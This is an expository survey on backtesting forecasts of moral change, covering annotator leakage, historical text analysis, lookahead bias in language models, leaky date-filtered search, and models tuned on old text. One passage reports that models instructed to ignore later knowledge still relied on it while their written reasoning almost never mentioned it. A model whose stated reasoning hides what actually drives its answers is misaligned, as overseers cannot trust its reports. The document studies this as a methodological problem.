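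The pandemic delayed data collection for the 2020 wave, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021. The researchers extended their forecasts from two years to three by making each predicted change 50% larger on the logit scale. The switch away from face-to-face interviews also cut the response rate from 60% to 17%. Registration preceded the release of the results but not necessarily the interviews, so the forecasters may already have lived through the period they were predicting, although they could not have known the survey's figures.

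The new wave covered 60 of the 102 opinions. The method met its criterion, with a mean squared error of 29.7 against 32.7 for predicting no change (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1.2 to 4.7). Trends also had an error of 29.7. Argument advantage predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the opinions, against 60% for trends and 50% for guessing. It explained 13% of the variance in the changes, and trends explained 11%.

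Forecasts based on argument advantage had 9% less error than a forecast of no change. In the backtest, they had 26% less error over two years and 32% less over four. Lookahead bias in the backtest would cause this difference, but so would the new survey method or an unusually turbulent period.

The researchers examined the second possibility by removing 14 items connected with the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. The success rate for direction rose to 76%, and the error fell to 15.7, compared with 18.3 for trends and 21.3 for no change. They clearly labelled this analysis as unregistered. The removed items cover police violence, the treatment of African Americans, free speech for racists, and free speech for advocates of military rule. Trends had a smaller error than argument advantage in all four themes, so removing these items was bound to improve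 argument advantage's results relative to trends. The events are a plausible reason for leaving the items out, but whoever chose them had already seen the results.

The registered test therefore shows that the method can forecast moral opinion somewhat better than assuming no change, but not that ratings of arguments forecast better than past trends. The researchers had not expected a difference to be visible within two years, only from 2022 onwards, and their published forecasts run to 2030. Checking all these forecasts against the 2022 and 2024 waves would be more informative than any further backtest. At least one prominent opinion has moved in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The share calling same-sex relations "not wrong at all" fell from 62% in 2021 to about 55% in 2024.

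A Swedish policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies, where several of the researchers work, already cites the 68% and 76% figures and recommends that officials routinely analyse moral arguments when drafting laws. It also describes the forecasts as more accurate than those from trends. They were more accurate on the direction of change, but the two tied on squared error in the registered test.

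### Does agreement among annotators rule out leakage?

The researchers defend the ratings mainly on the grounds that very different people give nearly the same ones. Vartanova and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and the United Kingdom and found largely similar results for women and men, young and old, liberals and conservatives, and people with and without higher education. They conclude that the fit between an argument and an opinion is close to an objective quality of the opinion. Eriksson and colleagues collected ratings for 27 issues in another American survey, and the scores from liberals and conservatives correlated at 0.92.

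This is good evidence against one kind of bias. If people simply gave the better arguments to their own side, liberals and conservatives would disagree about which opinion had the advantage. The procedure also makes every participant consider both sides.

But agreement among living people is weak evidence about *λ*. If everyone's rating contains the same leaked part, the groups can agree perfectly however large that part is. A conservative who opposes same-sex marriage has heard the argument from equal rights as often as a liberal has. Comparing age groups comes closer to a test across time, but the older participants have also lived through the change. Supporting the defence would require agreement between people of 1980 and people of 2020, which a survey carried out only in 2020 cannot show.

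Experiments on the mechanism provide a better argument because they need no ratings of the past, so the leak cannot affect them. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling showed people arguments on nine moral issues and measured whether they changed their minds, with a control group that received no arguments. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results support the theory's basic assumption that arguments from harm, fairness and liberty are generally more persuasive, especially among liberals. Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Jansson and Strimling's experiment makes the theory more plausible but does not establish how well it would have predicted the changes since 1980.

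### The test in 94 societies

The same 2025 study is the theory's broadest test, covering 33 moral issues in 94 societies with international surveys that began in the 1980s. The researchers estimated how fast opinion on each issue had changed worldwide and compared these rates with argument advantage. They recruited 965 people to provide the ratings, 628 from the United States and 337 from Greece, and each issue received at least 200 ratings.

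In the preregistered analysis, argument advantage correlated with the change in opinion at 0.87 for ten issues from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and at 0.54 for 15 issues from the International Social Survey Programme. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.83. The correlation was 0.63 when the analysis used all the data on all 33 issues. The change in opinion is in log odds over ten years, so a change of 0.64 means that the ratio of supporters to opponents grew by a factor of 1.9 in that time.

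| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change per decade (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

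In the illustrative model, leakage alone could produce a correlation of 0.63 only if the leaked part varied 0.81 times as much as the true ratings. For 0.87, it would have to vary almost 1.8 times as much. Annotators would have to be badly compromised for leakage to be that large, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result, though it could explain a good part of it.

The theory's clearest failure is also evidence against a strong leak. Support for equal rights for immigrants fell, yet annotators gave that position one of the highest argument advantages. If the ratings simply followed the trend in opinion, this one should have been low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing immigration raised economic and social concerns that moral arguments do not capture. The theory also missed on approval of beating children, though by less. However, the annotators came from only two countries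 and may have absorbed the trends there instead of the worldwide ones.

Annotators from Greece and the United States agreed almost perfectly, with a concordance of 0.96, where 1 means identical ratings. All the ratings are recent, and the researchers write that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages are stable over time. As indirect support, they point out that opinion trends have been stable, which the theory predicts if the advantages are stable too. But this uses the outcome to support the predictor, and opinions could also drift steadily for some other reason while ratings of the arguments drift with them.

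In the study, argument advantage predicted change better in societies that rely more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity. Leakage could produce this pattern too. Annotators from the United States and Greece know most about changes in countries like their own. If that knowledge shaped their ratings, the ratings would predict change best in similar societies. The data on how much each society relies on harm and fairness are also recent, from studies published between 2015 and 2021.

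### Reading old texts with modern labels

A book from 1850 records how people wrote in 1850 without relying on present-day annotators. But a computer needs some standard for recognising moral language, and that standard usually comes from the present.

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, traced the moral standing of words from 1800 to 1999. They used a separate set of word embeddings for each decade, which represent words as points so that words in similar contexts lie close together. Their standard was the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of moral words that psychologists published in 2009. They averaged the positions of its virtue words and of its vice words in each decade, then measured which average a word such as "slavery" was closer to. "Slavery" was on the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and moved towards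 vice over the next two centuries, with a drop in moral standing around the American Civil War.

The result is plausible, but people already knew what to expect. The comparisons with human judgement all use recent data. Predictions from the 1990s texts correlated at 0.48 with how acceptable respondents to a 2013 survey found eight topics, and at 0.43 with the share who said the topic was not a moral issue. Neither correlation shows whether the method is accurate for the 1850s.

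Xie and colleagues also used their method to search for the words that had moved most towards vice. Eight of the top ten started out in the category of respect for authority, including "cheerfulness" and "exertion". This may reflect English usage around 1800, or it may be an accident of applying a modern word list to old text. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth for this part, which makes the result hard to interpret. The method also tracks words, whose meanings can change. "Gay" acquired moral relevance largely because it came to mean homosexual, so its path does not show what people in 1850 thought of homosexuality.

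Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues describe a newer, more elaborate framework, HistMoral, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*. It starts from a dataset collected between 2011 and 2018, in which people wrote down the words that came to mind when they saw a given word. If 30 of 100 responses to "smoking" are moral terms, its moral relevance is 0.30. If 5 of those 30 are positive and 25 negative, its moral polarity is (5 − 25)/200 + 0.5 = 0.40, where 0.5 is neutral.

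No such data exist for 1850, so the researchers trained a neural network on American texts of the 2000s to estimate the scores from text. For that decade, they could compare its estimates with the association data. The network's inputs were information about which words occur next to each other and the output of BERT, a language model trained largely on modern text. The researchers then applied the network to each decade back to the 1850s. Its scores for the older decades are based on texts from the period, but it uses a rule learned from twenty-first-century data to turn those texts into moral scores.

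On words held out from training, the network's scores correlated at about 0.67 with the human ones. This test again concerns the present. To test the method on the past, Ramezani and colleagues checked cases that earlier research had established. Diseases scored much higher on moral relevance than random words, and political leaders scored higher than ordinary first names. The word "Axis" peaked in the 1940s, as expected. Countries scored higher in wartime than in peacetime, but only by 0.15 standard deviations. These checks would expose a useless method, but they are less suited to detecting one that projects modern moral associations onto the past, because most readers today would also expect cholera and Churchill to carry moral weight.

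### Reconstructing the past and predicting from it

Neither study claims to have predicted moral change from the as-of date. Ramezani and colleagues call their approach primarily descriptive and mention forecasting as a future use. Using later information is not in itself a flaw in descriptive work, and it often helps. A historian estimating what Americans thought in 1900 should use every source, including letters that surfaced in 1990 and statistical patterns learned from modern surveys, though the estimate can still be wrong.

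Reconstructed scores become a problem when someone uses them in a backtest. Suppose a tester finds that HistMoral's scores for 1900 predict which practices became unacceptable by 1950. Those scores depend on associations from the 2010s, which formed after the changes being predicted. A score can therefore be the best available estimate for 1900 and still be inadmissible in a forecast from that year.

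### AI models as annotators

Current AI models can rate thousands of historical passages cheaply, but there is little evidence on how well they recover past moral views. Ramezani and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, estimate the moral relevance of 117 categories such as diseases and crimes. Its answers correlated with the human association data at 0.57, against 0.74 for HistMoral. HistMoral had an advantage because it was trained on part of the same data, and GPT-4o is far behind today's models. The most important limitation is that the comparison used present-day data, so it doesn't measure how well either model recovers past moral views.

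A more capable model might match present-day raters almost perfectly and still be a poor source of evidence about 1850, because its training data also covers what happened later. Agreement between several models would be no more reassuring than agreement between liberals and conservatives, because the models learned from much the same record. One practical advantage of AI annotators is that a tester can give the same model hundreds of versions of a passage, with and without the date or the outcome, and measure how much the ratings change. This wouldn't work with human annotators because they would remember the earlier versions.

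### Getting better evidence

One remedy is to take arguments from debates of the period instead of asking people today to imagine them. In the 1970s, opponents of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed US constitutional ban on sex discrimination, warned that it would subject women to the military draft. A coder reading those debates would record an argument from harm that a present-day annotator might never think of. The coder also only has to identify which arguments appear, not judge how well they justify a position.

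Period debates, however, show which arguments politicians and journalists used, while argument advantage concerns which arguments ordinary people find applicable. An argument can also be rare in print because everyone takes it for granted. The tester should choose the documents by a fixed rule, such as every speech on the subject in a given session of Congress, or knowledge of the outcome will influence the selection.

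A second remedy is to hide dates and outcomes from the annotators. The tester can cut speeches into short passages, remove names and dates, modernise the spelling, and mix passages from winning and losing causes. This works for a dispute over Sunday trading but hardly for slavery, because any reader will recognise the subject. Asking annotators to ignore what they know is not a substitute, since Fischhoff's students could not do it. Asking them afterwards which way they think opinion moved is more useful. If annotators who know the outcome rate the arguments differently from those who don't, the difference is a rough measure of the leakage.

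The most direct check is to compare ratings from different decades. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) repeated a question from a 1974 study that had asked students how appropriate various everyday behaviours were. Most of the fourteen behaviours that appear in both studies had become less acceptable by 2023, above all fighting and arguing. An index of each behaviour's loudness, aggressiveness, use of space and lack of pleasure explained 64% of the variation in the changes.

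The outcome in this study is sound, because people rated appropriateness at both dates. But the index uses only ratings from 2023. If Americans have become less tolerant of arguing, they may also have come to see it as more aggressive, and the index would then partly measure the change it is supposed to explain. The researchers show that liberals and conservatives, young and old, agree closely on what is loud or aggressive. This agreement is fairly convincing evidence that the loudness ratings also apply to the past, since shouting was surely louder than eating in 1974. It is less convincing for aggressiveness, which leaves more room for moral judgement.

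With two rounds of ratings, a tester could estimate the leak directly. In the illustrative model, the true period rating cancels out when the first round is subtracted from the second:

*R*₂ − *R*₁ = *λ*(*C*₂ − *C*₁).

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the changes in support up to each round. If opinions that gained 0.5 on the logit scale between the rounds also gained 0.05 in argument advantage, *λ* is 0.1. Such a result could come from annotator bias or from changes in the arguments themselves. In either case, ratings from 2020 could not be used in place of ratings from 1980.

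It is too late to collect ratings from people in 1980, but the ratings that Vartanova and colleagues published in 2021 can serve as the first round of a repeated survey. The Institute for Futures Studies has proposed that Sweden's statistical agency and the SOM Institute, which runs national opinion surveys, try out questions on which values people associate with different positions. If they repeat such questions every few years, a forecaster in 2050 will be able to run a backtest from 2030 using ratings collected in 2030.

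## Later knowledge in language models and search tools

If the forecaster in 2050 were a language model trained on text from the 2040s, ratings collected in 2030 would not be enough for a clean backtest. The model could have learned the outcome from that text, even if the text didn't include the test question.

### How a model can learn the outcome

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, trace this kind of leakage to a common cause. Events after the as-of date both decide the outcome and influence what people write between that date and the model's training cutoff, and the model learns from that writing.

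Suppose the as-of date is 2000 and the question is whether same-sex marriage will be legal throughout the United States by 2020. The Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015. Wedding announcements, tax guides and novels from the following years reflect that decision, though most never mention the court. A tester who searched the training data for the test question would find nothing, but the model could still answer it from what it learned from those texts.

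*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an example from finance. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by roughly 318% during the next day's trading. The researchers asked Llama 3.3, a Meta model with a training cutoff of December 2023, whether the price went up or down on July 29. They gave it the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, but no news. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest had included the headline about the loan, a correct prediction would have been weak evidence that the model could interpret headlines.

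### Present-day preferences

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then tune it on example answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. Paleka and colleagues note that a stated training cutoff may cover only the first stage, in which case ratings collected later leak a little information about the future. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, avoid existing collections of example answers because people or modern models wrote them, and any later knowledge in them is hard to detect.

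Tuning is a minor route for leakage in stock price predictions, but it could be a major one in moral predictions. Suppose a tester tells a model to reason as of 1850 about whether English wives will gain control of their own property. The model may recall nothing about the Acts of 1870 and 1882 that gave them this control. But its tuning has favoured answers that treat husband and wife as equals, so it will probably give the argument from equality more weight than the argument from family unity. If it then predicts that the argument it finds stronger will win, it will be right. The forecast leaks even if every fact in the model's reasoning dates from before 1850, because the preferences behind the tuning are partly a product of the moral change being predicted.

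This leak improves results in every backtest in which opinion moved towards today's views, but it does not help predict opinion in 2060. A tester could look for it by comparing a model's forecasts before and after preference tuning. A large difference would suggest this leak, but a small one would not rule it out, since the text used in the first stage of training also carries present-day values.

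### What a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull towards the outcome. Let *h* be the honest forecast, which uses only admissible information, and let *Z* be the outcome, 1 or 0, as before. The model's actual forecast is

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wZ*,

where *w* is between 0 and 1. At *w* = 0 nothing leaks, and at *w* = 1 the model simply reports the outcome. Subtracting *Z* from both sides gives *p* − *Z* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *Z*), so the Brier score falls from (*h* − *Z*)² to (1 − *w*)²(*h* − *Z*)². The improvement is

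(*h* − *Z*)² · *w*(2 − *w*).

If a forecaster with no later knowledge gives a 30% chance to a moral change that then occurs, the forecaster's Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

| Pull *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Moving a forecast halfway to the actual outcome achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in squared error, because halving an error divides its square by four. The resulting forecast of 65% looks like the honest judgement of a thoughtful, moderately confident forecaster who turned out to be right.

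The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes. For example, a test might include ten changes that all happened, nine of which an honest forecaster would have given a 90% chance and one a 30% chance. If *w* = 0.5 for every change, the one surprising change accounts for 84% of the improvement. An average rate of leakage across questions can therefore be misleading. The surprising changes in moral history are often also the famous ones, which a model has read the most about.

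To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie deliberately introduced leakage. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5, on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), except that one copy saw invented news reports stating the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions and the other saw the same reports with the outcomes removed. The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64. With no reports, the copies scored about the same. One report improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. At 64 reports, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

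The formula predicted the gains well for most levels of difficulty but overstated them for the hardest questions, where *w* dropped from about 0.5 to 0.16. With *w* = 0.16, the forecast in the example would rise only to 41%, giving a Brier score of 0.35. But the copies saw at most 64 short reports on each question. A current model has read far more about the abolition of slavery, so the pull on its forecasts may be much stronger.

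### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot measure leakage

Testers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, they suspect that it memorized the answers. But a model also has more and fresher background knowledge about the time near its cutoff, so it may legitimately forecast events from that time better, an effect Zhang and Stadie call recency.

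Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Perhaps its honest score before the cutoff would also have been 0.10, and recency explains the whole difference. Perhaps it would have been 0.20, and leakage explains the whole difference. The tester observes only

observed score = honest score − leakage.

Any honest score from 0.10 to 1 fits the data if leakage accounts for the rest, so leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.90. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone cannot narrow this range. Testing more questions gives a more precise estimate of the 0.10 but does not show how to divide it. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that the test is free of leakage, because leakage may be compensating for weaker honest performance on the older questions.

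They also show that the check can flag models that could not have memorised the outcomes. They scored five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Relative to human forecasters, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061, and would have failed the check. This argument assumes that the stated cutoffs are accurate. The gaps all shrank sharply when the researchers compared the five models over the same period, which supports that assumption.

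### A known cutoff or a clean control model

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest, such as the model's exact training cutoff date. Background knowledge should fade gradually around the cutoff, but memory of outcomes stops there. Any jump in the model's error between questions resolved just before the cutoff and those resolved just after it therefore measures leakage near that date. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

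The other source is a control model that has seen none of the outcomes in the test. Suppose the model under test worsens from 0.10 to 0.20 across its cutoff, and the control worsens from 0.18 to 0.22 on the same questions. The control's change of 0.04 cannot come from leakage. Subtracting it from the tested model's change of 0.10 gives an estimated leakage of 0.06, and the corrected score for the earlier questions is 0.16. The control may be worse overall, but its performance has to vary with the timing of the questions in the same way as the tested model's would without leakage. A control that is too weak to benefit from recency makes leakage seem larger than it is. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control, their main estimate rose to 0.055, although a well-matched control had shown no significant leakage.

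The methods detected the planted leakage, but the jump at the cutoff was 0.052, about twice the average gain of 0.024 per question. Since 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model had also learned to lean towards "no", which made its later forecasts worse and widened the jump. Among commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when compared with live forecasts from earlier OpenAI models, but only 0.034, which was not significant, when compared with other companies' models. Five other models showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, but these tests could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.05 to 0.1, and even 64 planted reports per question had produced a gain of only 0.063.

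### Changes that take decades

Neither reference is usable for slow moral changes. The cutoff method needs many questions that resolve within a few months on either side of the cutoff, but the GSS normally produces results every two years, and no one can date Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations to a particular month. Slow changes are also largely visible before their official date. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 can predict fairly well what the 2026 survey will find, and Zhang and Stadie note that such partly settled outcomes shrink the jump. Even a clear jump would measure leakage only around 2026, and extending the estimate back to questions about 1990 would require strong assumptions.

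A control model for a test running from 1980 to 2020 could not be trained on any text from after 1980. Zhang and Stadie reject retraining a clean reference model because its cutoff would have to precede every question, which would make it too outdated to stand in for the model under test. The series of dated models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) begins in 1999, too late for such a test. He, Lv and colleagues also list StoriesLM, which was trained on news articles up to 1963, but it would be a very weak control because it has only 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 8 billion for the version of Llama 3.1 they use.

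Separating recency from recall would not fully fix such a test. With an as-of date of 1980, a model's background knowledge of the 1990s is inadmissible even if the model has memorised no survey results. It makes more sense to use a model with an early cutoff as the forecaster itself. The 1999 models could forecast changes since 2000, and models trained from scratch on pre-1931 text could forecast changes over most of the twentieth century.

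### Measurements from finance

Finance researchers have measured leakage in several ways, and their results range from modest to large. Yan and colleagues trained DatedGPT, a family of twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models classified news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and the researchers compared the labels for 61,290 headlines with the next day's returns. The clean test used the previous year's model to label each year's headlines, while the leaky test used the 2024 model to label them all.

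A one-standard-deviation rise in the signal was associated with returns 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher in the clean test and 33.0 higher in the leaky one. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. Leakage raised measured performance by about 15%. The paper's summary gives a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. That figure measures how well the difference between the leaky and clean signals predicts returns, so it does not mean that leakage nearly doubled performance.

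Gao and colleagues measure how much a single model recalls. Their lookahead propensity is the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down", as opposed to "unknown", when it sees only a company and a date. Forecasts based on headlines were more accurate when this propensity was high, and an increase of one standard deviation strengthened the link between forecast and return by 32%. For forecasts of companies' capital spending, the figure was 12%. The effect was no longer statistically significant after the training cutoff, as expected if memory was the cause. But the propensity also falls almost to zero after the cutoff, which leaves little variation for estimating an effect.

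He and colleagues find a smaller problem. Portfolios based on their dated models had Sharpe ratios comparable to those based on the much larger Llama 3.1, and they conclude that lookahead bias is "modest". In a strict test for later knowledge, none of their models could name a president who first took office after its cutoff. However, the researchers used the language models only to turn headlines into numbers, and then fitted a separate equation to past returns to make the forecasts. A memorised outcome is less likely to affect the result this way than when a language model makes the forecast directly.

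*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents FinCAD, a method designed to suppress a model's memory while it answers. FinCAD runs the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt meant to trigger recall, then subtracts the second set of word scores from the first. Among five models trading shares in five very large companies, the biggest average cut in backtest returns was 67%.

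| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Models of one family with and without later text | Returns per unit of signal 17% higher with leakage |
| Gao and colleagues | Cases that one model recalls more or less strongly | Forecast's effect 32% or 12% stronger per standard deviation of recall |
| He and colleagues | Small clean models and a large leaky one | Similar Sharpe ratios |
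| Li, Wang and Ma | One model with and without memory suppression | Returns up to 67% lower with suppression |

These figures measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement. The 67% is the largest of five model averages and comes from companies that the press covers constantly. Suppression may also remove some legitimate reasoning. Yan and colleagues' comparison within one model family is the cleanest of the four, but its models are tiny by current standards and probably memorise less than large ones. None of the figures transfers to moral prediction, because a major moral change leaves far more trace in later text than a day's return on an ordinary share.

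### Stated cutoffs and instructions to forget

Choosing questions that resolved after a model's stated cutoff may not prevent leakage. Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and they do not guarantee that the model contains no later information. Paleka and colleagues tested a 2024 version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it identified no meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The answer may have been a guess, since by October the press was already discussing a visit. Instructions that developers add after training can also reveal later events. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

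Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months, or using the release date as the cutoff. A few months hardly matter for a change that takes decades, but they do matter for a forecast of the next GSS wave, because journalists and other pollsters report on the same opinions before the survey results come out.

For older questions, some testers tell the model to ignore what it learned after the as-of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions, using January 2023 as the date. Without the instruction, the models did far better on questions resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers political events so heavily, as it does moral reforms.

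The gap is between scores on questions from before and after the cutoff, so recency or harder questions could explain part of it. To check this, the researchers compared two models on questions from late 2024, which fell before the cutoff of one DeepSeek model and after that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both. This comparison can't separate memorised answers from fresher background knowledge, but a model that had followed the instruction would have used neither.

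Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal whether its forecast relies on later knowledge. About 98% of the written explanations did not refer to later events, yet the forecasts were more accurate than they should have been without that knowledge. Models trained to reason mentioned later events slightly less often, but their forecasts were too accurate by a wider margin. A forecast that cites only pamphlets from before 1850 can therefore still depend on what happened afterwards.

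Methods that act on the model's word scores are more promising than instructions, but they don't fit moral questions well. FinCAD targets confidence that varies by date, which suggests a memorised price movement, and is designed to leave steady beliefs such as "NVIDIA is a strong company" unchanged. It would therefore also leave a present-day moral verdict in place. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, steer a large model with two small ones, one tuned on text to forget and one on text to keep. This method does not depend on dates, and a tester could in principle use moral writing from after 1850 as the text to forget and earlier moral writing as the text to keep. But their financial tests involved forgetting mergers and old airline results, not forecasting from a past date. Texts from the two periods would also differ in vocabulary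 and style.

### Search tools

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, the tester usually sets the search engine to return only pages from before the as-of date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well this works on Google and DuckDuckGo, using 393 resolved questions.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
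|---|---|---|
| contains major later information | 71% | 81% |
| directly reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article contained no later information, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Other pages carried wrong dates. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, and this omission revealed the answer to the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

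Leaks made a language model's forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, the model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The researchers chose these questions because their search results leaked the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. They also used the same model to detect leaks and to make forecasts, though its leak ratings agreed reasonably well with those of human readers.

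Leakage was worse for older dates. About 46% of the pages returned for as-of dates in 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. Moral backtests go back much further, to times when few or no web pages existed, so nearly everything a web search finds about those times is a later copy or account.

Even a page published before the cutoff can leak later knowledge through its rank in the search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit before 2020, Google returned an article on how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected that date with American politics before the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues cannot prove that later events caused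 these rankings, but the search engine has changed since 2018.

For moral questions, the leak through search rankings may be the hardest to notice. Someone who searches for eighteenth-century writing on animals will quickly find Jeremy Bentham's remark that the question is whether they can suffer. The remark comes from a footnote in a 1789 law book, and it ranks highly because animal advocates have quoted it ever since. A forecaster who reads the top ten results gets authentic old texts, but later generations selected them for having been right.

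El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen copies of the web, and Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking results by simple word counts or with older software. A historical tester could do both by searching a complete run of newspapers for plain keywords. The results would be less relevant, but a reader in 1789 also had to find Bentham's footnote among everything else in print. However, a present-day tester or model would still choose the keywords with the benefit of later knowledge.

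### Filtering claims one by one

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check the forecaster's reasoning instead of its sources. Their system, TimeSPEC, first has a model search for evidence and draft a forecast. It then breaks the reasoning into individual claims and determines the earliest date when each was public knowledge. It discards claims from after the as-of date, searches for replacements and checks those too. The model makes its final forecast from only the question and the approved claims.

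The leakage rate weights each claim by its influence on the forecast. If a forecast uses three claims with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first includes information from after the cutoff date, the leakage rate is 50%. In tests with three models on 1,942 old forecasting questions, date-limited search alone gave leakage rates of 4.7% to 13.1%. TimeSPEC reduced them to between 0.8% and 1.8% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

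The benefit depended on the task. Filtering hardly changed the results for Supreme Court cases, where earlier rulings are good evidence. The researchers also had a model rank stocks as of December 1, 2019, by their returns over the next six months, which included the start of the pandemic. Its score, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.704 with a simple instruction to respect the date to 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues regard the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved before Covid, but they had no such analyst's score for comparison, and by their own measure 12% of the influential reasoning was still leaked. They acknowledge that the system blocks later knowledge without removing it. The same model still selects which old facts to mention, and its selection can reflect the outcome even if every fact passes the filter.

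TimeSPEC has a further weakness with moral claims. It treats timeless truths as safe at any date, which is sensible for arithmetic. But "All people have an equal right to liberty" could be classed as a timeless truth or as a claim published long before 1800, so the filter would let it through in a forecast of abolition. The filter would catch "Parliament abolished slavery in 1833" but miss the present-day conviction that the argument from liberty outweighs the planters' property rights.

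A stricter filter could allow only claims about who held which view and when, such as the claim that Philadelphia's Quakers barred slaveholders from membership in 1776. This would keep the model's judgments out of the stated evidence. The model would still have to estimate how much the Quakers' decision mattered, and it learned that from histories written after abolition.

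## Models trained or tuned on old text

A language model trained on histories of abolition cannot reliably make predictions without drawing on them, so some researchers try to build models that reflect an earlier period. They either tune a modern model by training it further on old text, or train a historical language model from scratch using only text from before a chosen date. Tuning takes little compute, but the model retains what it learned from modern text. Training from scratch keeps out most later knowledge, but it needs far more old text and produces a weaker model.

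### ProgressGym's model for each century

ProgressGym is an early attempt to tune models on old text. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of books, legal documents, letters and newspapers dated from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they tuned a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's texts. These 18 models stand in for the people of each century.

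The researchers measure a model's values by asking it 5,104 questions. They started with 1,868 questions from three modern sources: a set of moral dilemmas written for language models, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a questionnaire about worldviews. They added rephrased versions and similar questions written by a language model. They condense the answers into 19 numbers, such as how strongly the model avoids deception or favours loyalty to its group. Two models count as close if their lists have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional.

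The prediction task moves through history one century at a time. At each step, an AI model learns which of two answers the current century's stand-in prefers on each question. Its values are then compared with those of the stand-ins for every century, and it receives the score

Σₘ max_{k ≥ m} cos(*φ*(*θ*), *φ*(*s*ₖ)),

where *φ*(*θ*) is the AI model's list of values and *φ*(*s*ₖ) is that of the stand-in for century *k*. For each century *m*, the formula takes the best match with that century or any later one, so resembling a late century counts for more. With three centuries, a model whose similarities are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 2.5. If the similarities are 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, it scores 3.0. A perfect total over the whole task is 45.

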